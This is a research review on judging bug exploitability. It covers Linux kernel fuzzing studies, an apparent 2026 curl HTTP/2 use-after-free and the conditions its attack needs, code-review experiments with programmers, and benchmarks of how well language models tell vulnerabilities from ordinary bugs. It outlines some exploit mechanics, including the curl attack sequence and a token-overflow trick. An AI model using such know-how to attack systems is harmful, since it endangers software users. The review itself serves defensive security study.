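One working attack proves that a bug is exploitable, but proving that it isn't requires ruling out every possible attack from every weird state the bug can lead to. Even Dullien's toy computer, with 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, has 2²⁰⁹⁷¹⁵² possible memory contents. The weird machine is also undocumented, so an attacker has to discover by experiment what each input does. If an expert tries to write an exploit and fails, the bug may be unexploitable, or the expert may have run out of time or ideas.

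The second claim is easy to prove when the bug can never occur. *Assessing security vulnerabilities*, Nossum's guide to rating Linux kernel fixes, gives the example of code that uses a pointer before checking whether it is null. The code runs only when the kernel unloads a certain module. The pointer is null only if the module failed to load, and in that case the kernel never runs the unloading code. Any careful programmer could make this argument, but it doesn't work for a bug that can corrupt memory.

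Dullien lists flaws that much of the field wrongly believed attackers couldn't exploit. One was a bug that made the Apache web server copy data with a "negative" length, which the computer treats as an enormous number. In 2002 a group published a working exploit for it, even though such a copy seems certain to crash the program. Under Lacombe and Bardin's weights, such a flaw would count as almost harmless.

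### Linux bugs rated too low, then too high

Google's syzbot service continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. It normally stops each test at the first error and names the bug report after that error. Developers appear to use these names to set priorities, since they took an average of 29 days to fix out-of-bounds writes and 89 days to fix out-of-bounds reads.

In *SyzScope*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a bug's first reported error is a good guide to how dangerous the bug is. They took 1,170 bugs whose reports showed only a bad read, a warning or another error they classed as low-risk. Then they looked for high-risk effects, such as writing to memory the kernel shouldn't touch or running code at an address taken from such memory.

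The system spent up to eight hours on each bug. If the bug already had a fix, the system first tried variations of the original test and let the kernel continue after the first error. It then searched for dangerous operations later in the code. Finally, it used symbolic execution to check whether an attacker who controlled the contents of the affected memory could reach those operations.

The system found high-risk effects in 183 of the bugs (16%). It found them in 137 of the 287 reports of bad reads (48%), but in only 46 of the other 883 reports (5%).

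One of these bugs was an out-of-bounds read in the code that manages network traffic. The kernel almost always crashed soon afterwards, so the bug looked minor. But the values it read were addresses. If an attacker filled the neighbouring memory with suitable data, the kernel did not crash, but wrote to one address the attacker chose and then ran code at another. The researchers confirmed this with an exploit. The kernel developers had taken almost four months to fix the bug, and nobody had assigned it a CVE number. *GREBE*, another study of kernel bugs, also warns that the reported error may depend on how a test triggers the bug.

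A high-risk effect doesn't prove that a bug is exploitable. Zou and colleagues had tested the development version of Linux, which few people use. *SyzBridge* (Zou, Hao and colleagues, 2024) ran the tests for the same 183 bugs on Ubuntu, Fedora, Debian and SUSE. Only 39 of the bugs appeared on any of these systems, and an ordinary user could trigger only two.

Many of the tests failed for incidental reasons, so the failures don't show that the earlier study exaggerated the danger. In one case, Ubuntu hadn't loaded the module that contained the bug, but an ordinary user could make the kernel load it. The researchers built a system that adapts tests to each distribution and used it to examine a larger set of 282 high-risk bugs. They judged that ordinary users could probably exploit 53 of them on at least one distribution. Only five such bugs had been publicly known. The researchers then wrote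 exploits for five more, which leaves most of the 53 probably exploitable but unproven.

Tools can also rate harmless bugs as dangerous. Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018), in *Chaff Bugs*, added bugs to three programs to waste attackers' time. They designed each bug so it could crash the program but never give an attacker control. When they ran a popular tool for sorting crashes on 2,864 of these bugs, it labelled 1,904 "exploitable" and the other 960 "probably exploitable".

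The test was unfair in one respect, because such tools are designed to err on the side of caution. It does show how little an analyst can learn from a crash about whether a bug is exploitable. To recognise one of these bugs as harmless, an analyst would have to check every path that leads to the crash, because another path might let more dangerous values through. Even Hu and colleagues couldn't be certain that their own bugs were harmless. Their argument for some of them relied on a close reading of one version of a memory allocator, and they acknowledged that they might have missed something.

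### Two kinds of proof

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence. A *proof of vulnerability* is a test that makes a piece of software, run in isolation, violate a security property. A *proof of exploitability* is an attack on a complete, running system that gives the attacker a new ability, such as reading files or getting past a login.

An AddressSanitizer report on the 16-byte routine would count as proof of a vulnerability, wherever the length came from. To prove exploitability, someone would have to send a packet to a product that uses the routine and gain something by it.

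The Antiproof system uses language models to search for flaws and write both kinds of proof. A separate program checks each attack by setting a challenge. To test whether an attack can read files, for instance, the program hides a random secret in a file and accepts the attack only if the attack returns the secret, so a persuasive but false report fails. The researchers scanned 50 widely used open-source projects, including the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD, the computer emulator QEMU, and vLLM, which runs language models.

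| Project | Suspected flaws | Proofs of vulnerability | Proofs of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 4,118 | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD | 3,828 | 180 | 3 |
| QEMU | 460 | 36 | 0 |
| vLLM | 251 | 56 | 49 |
| All 50 projects | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 |

Overall, 42% of the proofs of vulnerability led to a proof of exploitability. The other 702 flaws aren't necessarily harmless. Shakevsky and colleagues point out that a failed proof shows only that one attempt failed, and that some attacks require combining several vulnerabilities. FreeBSD's low number could mean that its flaws are hard to exploit or that the system was bad at attacking FreeBSD.

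The 510 successes also call for some caution. They aren't all takeovers, because crashing a service counts as a new ability. Language models inferred the trust boundaries from each project's documentation, and the maintainers may disagree with those boundaries. By publication, the researchers had selected 100 findings for manual review and received 12 CVE numbers.

Research on static analysers, which examine code without running it, seldom produces the stronger kind of evidence. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 of these tools, selected from 6,661 papers published up to the end of 2024, and concluded that the vulnerabilities the tools detect are rarely exploitable. Some of those flaws may seem unexploitable only because nobody tried hard enough to attack them.

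### Six conditions for one attack

In October 2026, curl's developers fixed one of the project's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Curl is a tool and library that many programs use to transfer data over the internet. The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, was a use after free in uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol that can carry several transfers over one connection. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described it on the blog daniel.haxx.se.

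The attack begins when a program uploads data to a malicious server. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer. Curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to the record that describes it. The program frees the record, and when curl later shuts down the connection, data from the server can end up in the freed memory. During the shutdown, curl sends the server a request that reveals some of the program's memory addresses. The server can use those addresses to change which code curl runs next, by replacing an address in the old record.

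The developers graded the flaw "high" and not "critical" because a successful takeover depends on six conditions:

1. The victim uploads data to the attacker's server, which must have a valid certificate.
2. The upload is about 135 kilobytes.
3. The attacker knows what type of processor the victim's computer has.
4. The program allocates memory in a particular order and in particular sizes. This varies with the Linux distribution, the application and other software.
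5. Two other libraries, nghttp2 and OpenSSL, behave in a particular way.
6. The attack code fits into about 23 bytes.

Stenberg expected most attempts to cause only a crash, with a slim chance of a takeover. That is reasonable for an attack on a random curl user, but an attacker who picks a target doesn't have to rely on luck for several of the conditions. If a manufacturer sells a million identical devices that upload files of the right size, they all have the same processor and libraries, and probably the same order of allocations. The attacker can buy one and experiment until the attack works. Getting the devices to upload to the wrong server would still be difficult.

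The list also depends on how much the analysts have discovered. An analyst who had found the use-after-free but not the leaked addresses would have counted the unpredictable memory layout as a seventh obstacle. The grade didn't delay the developers much, as they confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

### Exploitable but not exploited

VulnCheck's figure of about 1.4% covers only flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so the rest aren't necessarily safe. Attackers need only a few flaws that work well against valuable targets.

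The share is also of little use for judging an individual bug. Syzbot reported a use-after-free bug in Linux that could give an attacker full control of most Android phones, and the kernel developers fixed it within 52 days. The fix took more than a year to reach Android because nobody had recognised the security impact. According to Zou and colleagues, Google realised how serious the bug was and obtained a CVE number for it (CVE-2019-2215) only after catching attackers using it.

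### Number every fix, or ask for an attack

One response to this uncertainty is to stop trying to pick out the dangerous bugs. *CVEs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, states that "almost any bug might be exploitable to compromise the security of the kernel". The kernel's CVE team therefore aims to assign a CVE number to any bug fix that might matter for security, usually after the fix has been released. This standard is much looser than the one in the kernel's threat model.

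The policy makes it less likely that a fix will go unnoticed, as the one for Android phones did, but it also sends users a large number of CVEs that mostly don't apply to them. The team doesn't say which ones do because it doesn't know how anyone uses the kernel. It recommends installing every update, which is sound advice for a laptop but hard to follow for a hospital that must test each change before using it.

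Linus Torvalds and the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, have argued for handling security bugs like any other bugs. This spares volunteers secret discussions and special deadlines. But attackers can then read about a flaw before users have a fix, and a dangerous bug may get no priority over a trivial one.

Curl has adopted part of this approach. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, and keeps only more serious ones private. Stenberg admitted that this gives attackers slightly more time, but thought people were unlikely to publish a serious flaw by mistake because researchers almost never understate their findings. That may be true of people who want credit for a discovery, but the syzbot reports show that an automatic label can understate the danger.

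Curl's developers have also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reported that a scanning service run by Anthropic had sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The developers accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one report had the problem backwards. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, because the project had since begun to reject vulnerability claims for flaws very unlikely to affect a real user.

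The opposite policy counts a bug as exploitable only when someone demonstrates an attack. Google's kernelCTF programme, for example, checks whether a submitted exploit can run code in the Linux kernel. This produces few false alarms and protects maintainers from speculative reports. However, Nossum thinks requiring a full exploit sets too high a burden of proof, because it would exclude many bugs that someone could exploit with enough time and effort. Users also stay exposed while researchers work on the demonstration.

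Nossum recommends assuming the worst about a bug unless there is specific evidence against it, and treating anything that can cause an invalid memory access as a possible route to higher privileges. To keep this from covering every bug, the guide excludes flaws that can't cause harm on any current system, such as a missing check for an error that never occurs in practice, but many harmless bugs will still get alarming scores.

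Stenberg wrote that producing a test that triggers a flaw used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two, so maintainers can reasonably ask for one with every report. But if they close a report because the test only crashes the program, they may repeat the mistake that developers made with the network traffic bug.

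## Do experienced programmers recognise vulnerabilities without security training?

Programmers have to notice a flaw before they can judge how dangerous it is, and many miss vulnerabilities when they read code. They may not know that a type of vulnerability exists, for example that text typed by a visitor can change a database query. They may know this but not think of it because they are reading the code for other reasons. Or they may not understand the code well enough to see where the visitor's text ends up.

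These explanations imply different results. If programmers know about a type of flaw but aren't thinking about security, telling them to look for vulnerabilities should be enough for them to find it. If they don't know about that type of flaw, a general warning should help little. If they can't trace the code, they should also miss ordinary bugs that are equally hard to trace.

Researchers have tested this mostly through code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they go into a product.

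### The same mistake with and without a famous attack

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java from a system that manages employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years' professional programming experience. The instructions didn't mention security. The code contained an ordinary bug and one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random. One was an SQL injection. The other was a number that the program accepted without checking its range, so that a user could gain something by entering a negative value. (If a program subtracts the days of leave an employee requests, a request for −5 days adds five.)

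After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again.

| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found it unprompted | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it. The warning contained no information about databases, so they must already have known enough to recognise the flaw. Most of them said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. No comparison group took a second look without a warning, so some may have found the flaw just because they had more time.

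Reviewers found the unchecked quantity only a third as often as the SQL injection, even though it has the same cause and takes less specialised knowledge to spot, because there is no second language to understand. The warning helped just 7 of the 52 who had missed it. Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to the fame of SQL injection, which appears in textbooks and even in a well-known web comic. For the quantity, reviewers had to work out the attack themselves. This suggests that many programmers recognise particular attacks they have read about, rather than reasoning from a general rule about hostile input. But the two flaws also differ in how visible they are, because an SQL injection is a suspicious line of code and a missing range check is an omission.

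Eight of the people who missed the quantity flaw said they had found the ordinary bug and mistaken it for the vulnerability.

About half of the reviewers (76) found the ordinary bug, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to find the vulnerability. This gives little support to the idea that reviewers missed the vulnerability because they couldn't follow the code. Years of professional experience made no significant difference either. People who reviewed code often, or who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code, were better at finding the vulnerability.

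### What happens when reviewers know what to look for

In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions directly with 150 participants. The participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's unencrypted password to an error log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

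| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The security instructions about tripled the share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw. Braz and colleagues reported that the instructions made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The instructions defined a vulnerability but named neither flaw, so they can't have taught anyone that MD5 is weak. Many of the uninstructed reviewers must have known this but not been thinking about it.

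Lack of knowledge probably explains many of the remaining failures with MD5. Reviewers can't discover that the algorithm is weak by reading the code more carefully, because its weakness is a fact about cryptography. Those who missed it despite the security instructions mostly said they lacked knowledge or experience, while those who missed the logged password more often said they had overlooked it. Both groups gave these reasons after seeing the answers, so they may be partly excuses.

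The checklists made no significant difference, even though both contained items that pointed towards the two flaws. Lack of knowledge could still explain why reviewers missed them, because a reviewer prompted to consider the algorithm may not know that MD5 is a bad one. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 and judged it "a good choice". The groups were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the checklists.

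Prompting has a similar effect on people who write code. Braz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Naiakshina and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to program password storage. None of the 20 students whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security.

### Years of experience

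Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Braz and colleagues cite this study as evidence that security reviews are not very effective. The developers knew they were reviewing security, so the lack of a prompt can't explain what they missed. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more flaws because they were more willing to report code as vulnerable, rather than because they were better at telling vulnerabilities from harmless code.

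In *Defying the Odds*, Andreina, Giesen and colleagues (2024) studied 35 developers who work with Solana, a blockchain platform whose programs, called smart contracts, hold and transfer digital money. They gave the developers three files to review without mentioning security. Only seven developers found any of the planted vulnerabilities, none found them all, and 29 would have released at least one vulnerable file. The number of vulnerabilities a developer found was barely correlated with how long they had been reviewing Solana contracts.

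Recognising one of the flaws required only arithmetic. A function sent the same number of tokens to each account on a list. It first checked that the sender had enough by multiplying that number by the number of accounts, but the result had to fit in 64 bits. If an attacker sent 2⁶³ tokens to each of two accounts, the total of 2⁶⁴ would wrap around to 0. The check would then pass, and each account would receive 2⁶³ tokens that the sender never had. Of the 35 developers, 31 found neither this overflow nor a similar one in the same file.

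Most of these developers probably knew about overflows, since 23 of the 35 said they were confident about explaining and fixing integer bugs. One said he hadn't checked for security mistakes because the researchers hadn't asked for a security audit, which again suggests that the developers needed a prompt to look for them. But 30 of the 35 also reported none of the planted problems unrelated to security, such as single-letter variable names and very long lines. They may have read the code superficially, or thought these problems too trivial to mention.

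Andreina and colleagues scanned all 6,324 deployed Solana contracts for the type of flaw that their participants had found hardest to explain, and found it in only 14. The participants' results therefore don't mean that most Solana contracts are insecure. The researchers attribute much of the low rate to Anchor, a framework that performs some security checks automatically and that developers use for more than 88% of contracts. A low rate of vulnerabilities in finished software is thus weak evidence that its programmers could recognise one.

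*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) reports that experience also made no difference on smaller puzzles, which Oliveira and colleagues used to test whether developers could spot security problems caused by misunderstanding a library function. In a later Python version of the experiment, described in *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development* (2022), people with better long-term memory solved more of the puzzles, while short-term memory and memory span had no effect. Following a value through a program should depend partly on short-term memory, so this result fits a lack of relevant knowledge better than trouble tracing code. The puzzles were short, though, and real programs are much more demanding.

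Tracing may matter more in large changes. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarises a study by Paul and colleagues of 890 code reviews from the open-source version of ChromeOS, 374 of which had missed a security defect. Reviewers were more likely to miss defects when a change involved more directories, and more likely to find them when the review lasted longer. A change across many directories is harder to follow, but it also leaves reviewers less attention for each line.

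The kind of experience seems to matter more than the amount. Votipka and colleagues interviewed hackers and software testers in 2018 about how they find vulnerabilities. Votipka (2020) concluded in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* that experts and non-experts follow the same process, but experts can draw on a wider variety of security experience. If so, testers already know how to search a program and mainly lack knowledge of what to search for. However, interviews show how people describe their work and can't measure how many flaws each group would find in the same code.

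### Security bugs filed as ordinary bugs

Bug trackers provide non-experimental evidence, because people who report a problem often have to say whether it concerns security. *Data Quality Matters* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2011 in which 32% of those in the Linux kernel and 62% of those in the MySQL database had first appeared in the tracker as ordinary bugs.

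*How to Better Distinguish Security Bug Reports* (2019) attributes such mistakes to a lack of security expertise. But many reporters are ordinary users who have seen only a symptom, such as a crash, and have never read the code. They couldn't have traced the flaw even with security expertise.

These labels also end up in research datasets. Wu and colleagues reread the bug reports in five datasets used to train programs to identify security bugs, one from the Chromium browser and four from Apache projects. They found 749 security bugs labelled as ordinary and no ordinary bugs labelled as security bugs. When they corrected the labels, the programs' average *recall*, the share of security bugs they caught, nearly tripled. Precision, the share of their alarms that were right, rose by 46%. Part of this improvement may come from more accurate scoring, because the test data was corrected as well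 as the training data. Under the old labels, a program that correctly identified a mislabelled security bug was marked wrong.

The corrected labels are debatable too. Wu and colleagues counted memory leaks and null-pointer crashes as security bugs because attackers often exploit flaws of those types. One of their examples is a Chromium process that took up 1.6 gigabytes of memory after several days of use. The quoted report describes a nuisance, with no indication that an outsider could cause it, so the count of 749 may be too high.

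The Linux kernel's security team had the opposite problem, since most of the bugs people sent it were ordinary ones. These people had chosen to write to a security list and often used tools that look for security flaws, whereas most people who use a public tracker just want something fixed. The errors seem to depend on what the reporters were looking for, much as they did in the code review experiments.

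Datasets of vulnerable code have a related weakness. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021) explains that researchers usually take their vulnerable examples from public records and treat all other code as safe. The "safe" code therefore includes undiscovered vulnerabilities and ones that companies fixed without announcing them. Labels for ordinary bugs are also unreliable. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026) found that between 29% and 44% of the "bugs" in five datasets for locating faults were not bugs.

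### What carries over to language models

A language model that overlooks a vulnerability may still have the concept, as many of the reviewers did. The AI coding agents that wrote more secure code after a one-sentence reminder behaved much like the students in Naiakshina's study. To find out whether a model lacks the concept, researchers would need to test it with and without a warning and check that it can trace the code. Models trained on human labels may also learn the reporters' mistakes, and researchers who test with the same labels will mark some correct answers as wrong.

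Other results are specific to people. Volunteers get interrupted, lose interest or assume that someone else will check for security. A model may overlook a line, but not because it was skimming to finish work sooner. The weak effect of experience is also hard to apply to models, because a programmer can spend ten years writing code and read little about attacks, whereas a model trained on a broad sample of the internet is trained on both code and writing about attacks.

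The biggest difference is that no human group lacks the concept. One participant in the 2021 experiment didn't know that SQL injection was a vulnerability, but anyone who has used a password knows that strangers may try to get into an account. The human studies therefore compare people who know more about attacks with people who know less. They show that programming skill doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a vulnerability, but they don't show whether a programmer who had never heard of attackers could notice one.

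The closest evidence on that point comes from the 14 reviewers who found the unchecked quantity without being prompted. Their most common explanation was that they followed normal review practices, such as checking what users enter. A model could learn that habit from ordinary programming advice, which also recommends it for preventing crashes and wrong totals. But 52 other reviewers missed the flaw, even though they had presumably come across the same advice.

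## How well do language models tell vulnerabilities from other bugs?

The closest field evidence comes from curl, whose maintainers confirmed only five of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported in November 2026. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 91% of the reports identified a real problem but only 11% identified a vulnerability. One report suggested a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded on his blog (daniel.haxx.se) that the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities.

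The labels came from the model alone. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that nobody reviews or sorts the reports before they go to a project.

The scanner rated one of the 45 findings as medium severity and the other 44 as low. The curl maintainers agreed with four of the low ratings and lowered the other 41 findings by one grade each, which put one at low and 40 below low. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explained that the grade below low covers both reports with no security risk and reports whose risk is too small to count as low. Some of the 36 "ordinary bugs" may therefore carry a slight risk. Curl had also recently begun to require more risk for a low rating.

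The scanner also listed 23 findings as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers hadn't yet analysed. The most favourable assumption for the scanner is that all 23 were real bugs and none was a vulnerability. In that case, it sorted 64 real defects, of which five were vulnerabilities and 59 were ordinary bugs. It labelled all five vulnerabilities correctly, but only 23 of the 59 bugs (39%). Even this result could be luck, because assigning the 41 "vulnerability" labels at random among the 64 defects would label all five vulnerabilities correctly about one time in ten.

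The batch was also not a random sample of curl's flaws. Anthropic had already used the scanner to find the serious use-after-free that curl fixed in October, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the months before May. As developers fix the serious flaws, a smaller share of the remaining defects are vulnerabilities, so a larger share of a scanner's vulnerability reports will be wrong even if it distinguishes vulnerabilities from other bugs as well as before.

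### Other reviews of curl

| Source of the findings | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 | Not counted separately |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) |
| Other vulnerability reports in 2026 | Not stated | 15–16% (in April) | About 43% |

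The May review used Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had at first given only to selected organisations because it was good at finding security flaws. According to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the review's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and called another an ordinary bug. The other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned.

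The same report listed about 20 further findings as ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. So the May review mislabelled only one of roughly 21 ordinary bugs as a vulnerability, whereas the November scan mislabelled 36 of at most 59. A weaker model probably doesn't explain the difference, since Cornelißen reported that the scanner uses Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos. But someone outside the curl project ran the May analysis and sent Stenberg the report, and may have helped sort the findings. The maintainers also hadn't yet raised their threshold. Still, the May result would be surprising if such models couldn't tell vulnerabilities from other bugs at all.

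In June 2026, a security engineer from the company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported that one of the 22 resulting issues was a confirmed vulnerability and that the others were a mix of unclear documentation, ordinary bugs and a few false positives. The engineer may not have presented every issue as a vulnerability, so these figures don't give an error rate.

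The last row of the table isn't a baseline for humans working without AI. In April, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Approaching zero bugs?*, almost every security report already involved AI, and about 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. By October, Stenberg was writing that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. But a person decided to send each of these reports, unlike the scanner's findings. That person may have dropped some trivial findings, which would help explain why 43% of the reports were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's findings. The higher threshold in November probably accounts for part of the gap too.

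Stenberg thinks AI tools are still bad at telling vulnerabilities from other bugs, but he wrote on daniel.haxx.se that human reporters have the same problem.

### What the benchmarks compare

Few benchmarks test whether a model can tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Many vulnerability benchmarks instead pair vulnerable code with a secure version, such as the 16-byte routine without and with its length check. A model that can trace the length byte to the overflow will tell them apart, even if it cannot judge whether an attacker could exploit it. A test of security judgement would need a different pair, such as the same faulty routine reading network packets in one program and a compiled-in table in another.

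*TOSSS* (2026) tested whether models would choose secure code over vulnerable code, using examples based on CVE records. The models scored 0.756 on average for C and C++ and 0.740 for Java, where guessing would give about 0.5. Adding a hint about security raised the averages only to 0.777 and 0.770. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the one-sentence reminder to coding agents had a much larger effect on three of the four models, perhaps because the models in *TOSSS* see both versions side by side and need a reminder less.

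Models optimised for coding did not necessarily do well on this test, which is some evidence that coding skill alone is not enough for the task. However, the test included models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3 70B.

Other tests, such as the older dataset PrimeVul, present one function at a time. A single function, like the 16-byte routine, often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) cites Yildiz and colleagues, who found that real vulnerabilities can span several functions, so detecting them often requires following calls from one function to another. On that group's benchmark, AI agents that could look up a function's callers and the functions it calls were better at telling vulnerable code from its counterpart than models without this access. The models without access,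 however, often did better on F1, a score that combines the share of vulnerabilities caught with the share of alarms that are right.

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, gave models 150 functions in C, Java and Python and asked whether each was vulnerable or benign. Six general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the benign functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each flagged 103 of the 150 functions as vulnerable. On the C code, four of the six models caught at least 95% of the vulnerable functions, but at most 58% of the functions they flagged were vulnerable. Flagging every function would have done nearly as well, because the sample was split evenly between vulnerable and benign functions.

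These models raised too many alarms. But every function was either vulnerable or benign, so we can't tell from this test how a model would treat a function with a harmless bug. The researchers also work for a company whose own model performed best.

Some benchmarks test whether a model can trigger a flaw, without asking it to classify anything. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models reports of 344 known vulnerabilities in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, and asked for inputs that trigger them. The best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, succeeded on 58%. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) scores models by how many distinct crashes they cause, including timeouts and running out of memory. A crash that no outsider could cause in the real product would earn the same credit as a dangerous one.

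### Security reports among thousands of others

Tests based on bug trackers measure whether a model can tell security bugs from other bugs, but the model reads someone's description of the problem, not the code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction*, Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari (2026) used the five datasets relabelled by Wu, Zheng and colleagues. They sorted each project's reports by date and tested the models on the newer half.

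Two large models from 2025 received only a prompt with definitions of the two categories. The researchers also trained several small models on the older half of the reports, and DistilBERT did best on average. The table gives averages over the five projects.

| Model | Security reports caught | Alarms that were right | Other reports wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 22% | 18% |
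| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 26% | 5% |
| DistilBERT, trained on older reports | 36% | 75% | 1% |

With the same prompt, Gemini raised many false alarms, while GPT-4.1 missed most of the security reports. So not all language models over-report vulnerabilities.

The share of correct alarms is low partly because security reports are rare. Even a fairly accurate model raises mostly false alarms when other reports vastly outnumber the security ones. Chromium's test set contained 437 security reports and 20,533 others. Gemini flagged 91% of the security reports, or about 400, and 19% of the others, or about 3,900, so only 9% of its alarms were correct. In the test set for Derby, a database system, 97 of 500 reports were about security. Gemini caught fewer of the security reports there (68%) and flagged a similar share of the others (21%), yet 44% of its alarms were correct.

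DistilGPT-2, a much smaller model, did far better on Chromium. It has only about 82 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so it probably contains little information about attacks. After training on 20,970 older Chromium reports, it caught 79% of the security reports, and 84% of the reports it flagged were in fact security reports. On the other four projects, with only 500 training reports each, it caught at most 10%. This suggests that it learned how one project's reports look and how people had labelled them, not a general idea of security. It may have relied on wording that has little to do with the underlying flaw, but training on many past labelling decisions evidently helped more than the definitions in Gemini's prompt.

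### Both kinds of defect in one program

Galea Curmi and Wilde came closer to testing whether models can tell vulnerabilities from other bugs. They had each model label its findings as security vulnerabilities or ordinary bugs. They gave about 150 files from a real program, which passes requests to language models, to 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The vulnerabilities weren't public at the time, so the models couldn't have memorised reports about them.

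The researchers then reviewed the bugs, largely using other models, and counted a bug as a vulnerability only if an attacker could reach it and it had a security consequence. A crash caused by an attacker's input qualified, but the same crash caused by a malformed internal configuration file did not. The distinction is the same as the one between the 16-byte routine's packet and its compiled-in table.

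After the review, the findings consisted of 265 distinct vulnerabilities and 511 ordinary defects. Between 5.5% and 34.5% of each model's claimed vulnerabilities were wrong, unresolved or impossible to demonstrate. These percentages don't measure how often the models confused the two categories, because an ordinary bug mislabeled as a vulnerability is still a real finding.

By this rule, 34% of the confirmed defects were vulnerabilities, compared with 12% of the real problems among curl's 45 reports. The programs are very different, and one that constantly handles strangers' requests probably gives an attacker more ways to cause harm. But the rule also didn't account for the reasons maintainers give when they reject a report. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that a maintainer might reasonably accept some of the risks they counted, or might already block them in ways the source code doesn't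 show.

### Four kinds of mistake

Models can be wrong about the code itself, and this used to be common. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an earlier report that named a nonexistent function and included an invented crash and debugging session. The curl project ended its rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026, after a flood of such submissions. By October, Stenberg considered these submissions practically gone. At most four of the 45 findings in November were mistakes of this kind. Avoiding such mistakes mainly takes careful reading and testing, which any good programmer can do.

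A model can also understand the code but be wrong about who controls the input. Stenberg complained that AI tools construct bizarre sequences of calls or combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. In curl's library, the application's developer chooses the options, and an attacker usually can't control them. A model that treats the developer as an attacker will report vulnerabilities almost everywhere. Many of the misfiled reports to the Linux kernel's security team involved a similar mistake about what an attacker is assumed to control.

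General security knowledge could make this mistake more common, since it teaches people to distrust input. The model needs to know the project's threat model and understand how people use the software. When Galea Curmi and Wilde had models recheck their own findings, they told the models to state what the attacker already controls and not to assume the attacker controls trusted data. The check removed many false reports, but also about a tenth of the real defects the models had found.

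Three of the five claims in the May review described documented behaviour. Stenberg advises reporters that if the documentation describes a problem, it probably isn't a vulnerability. A model can avoid mistaking documented behaviour for a vulnerability by reading the manual, which requires no special knowledge of attacks. The advice has limits because documenting a dangerous behaviour doesn't make it safe, and the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers software that works as its makers intended.

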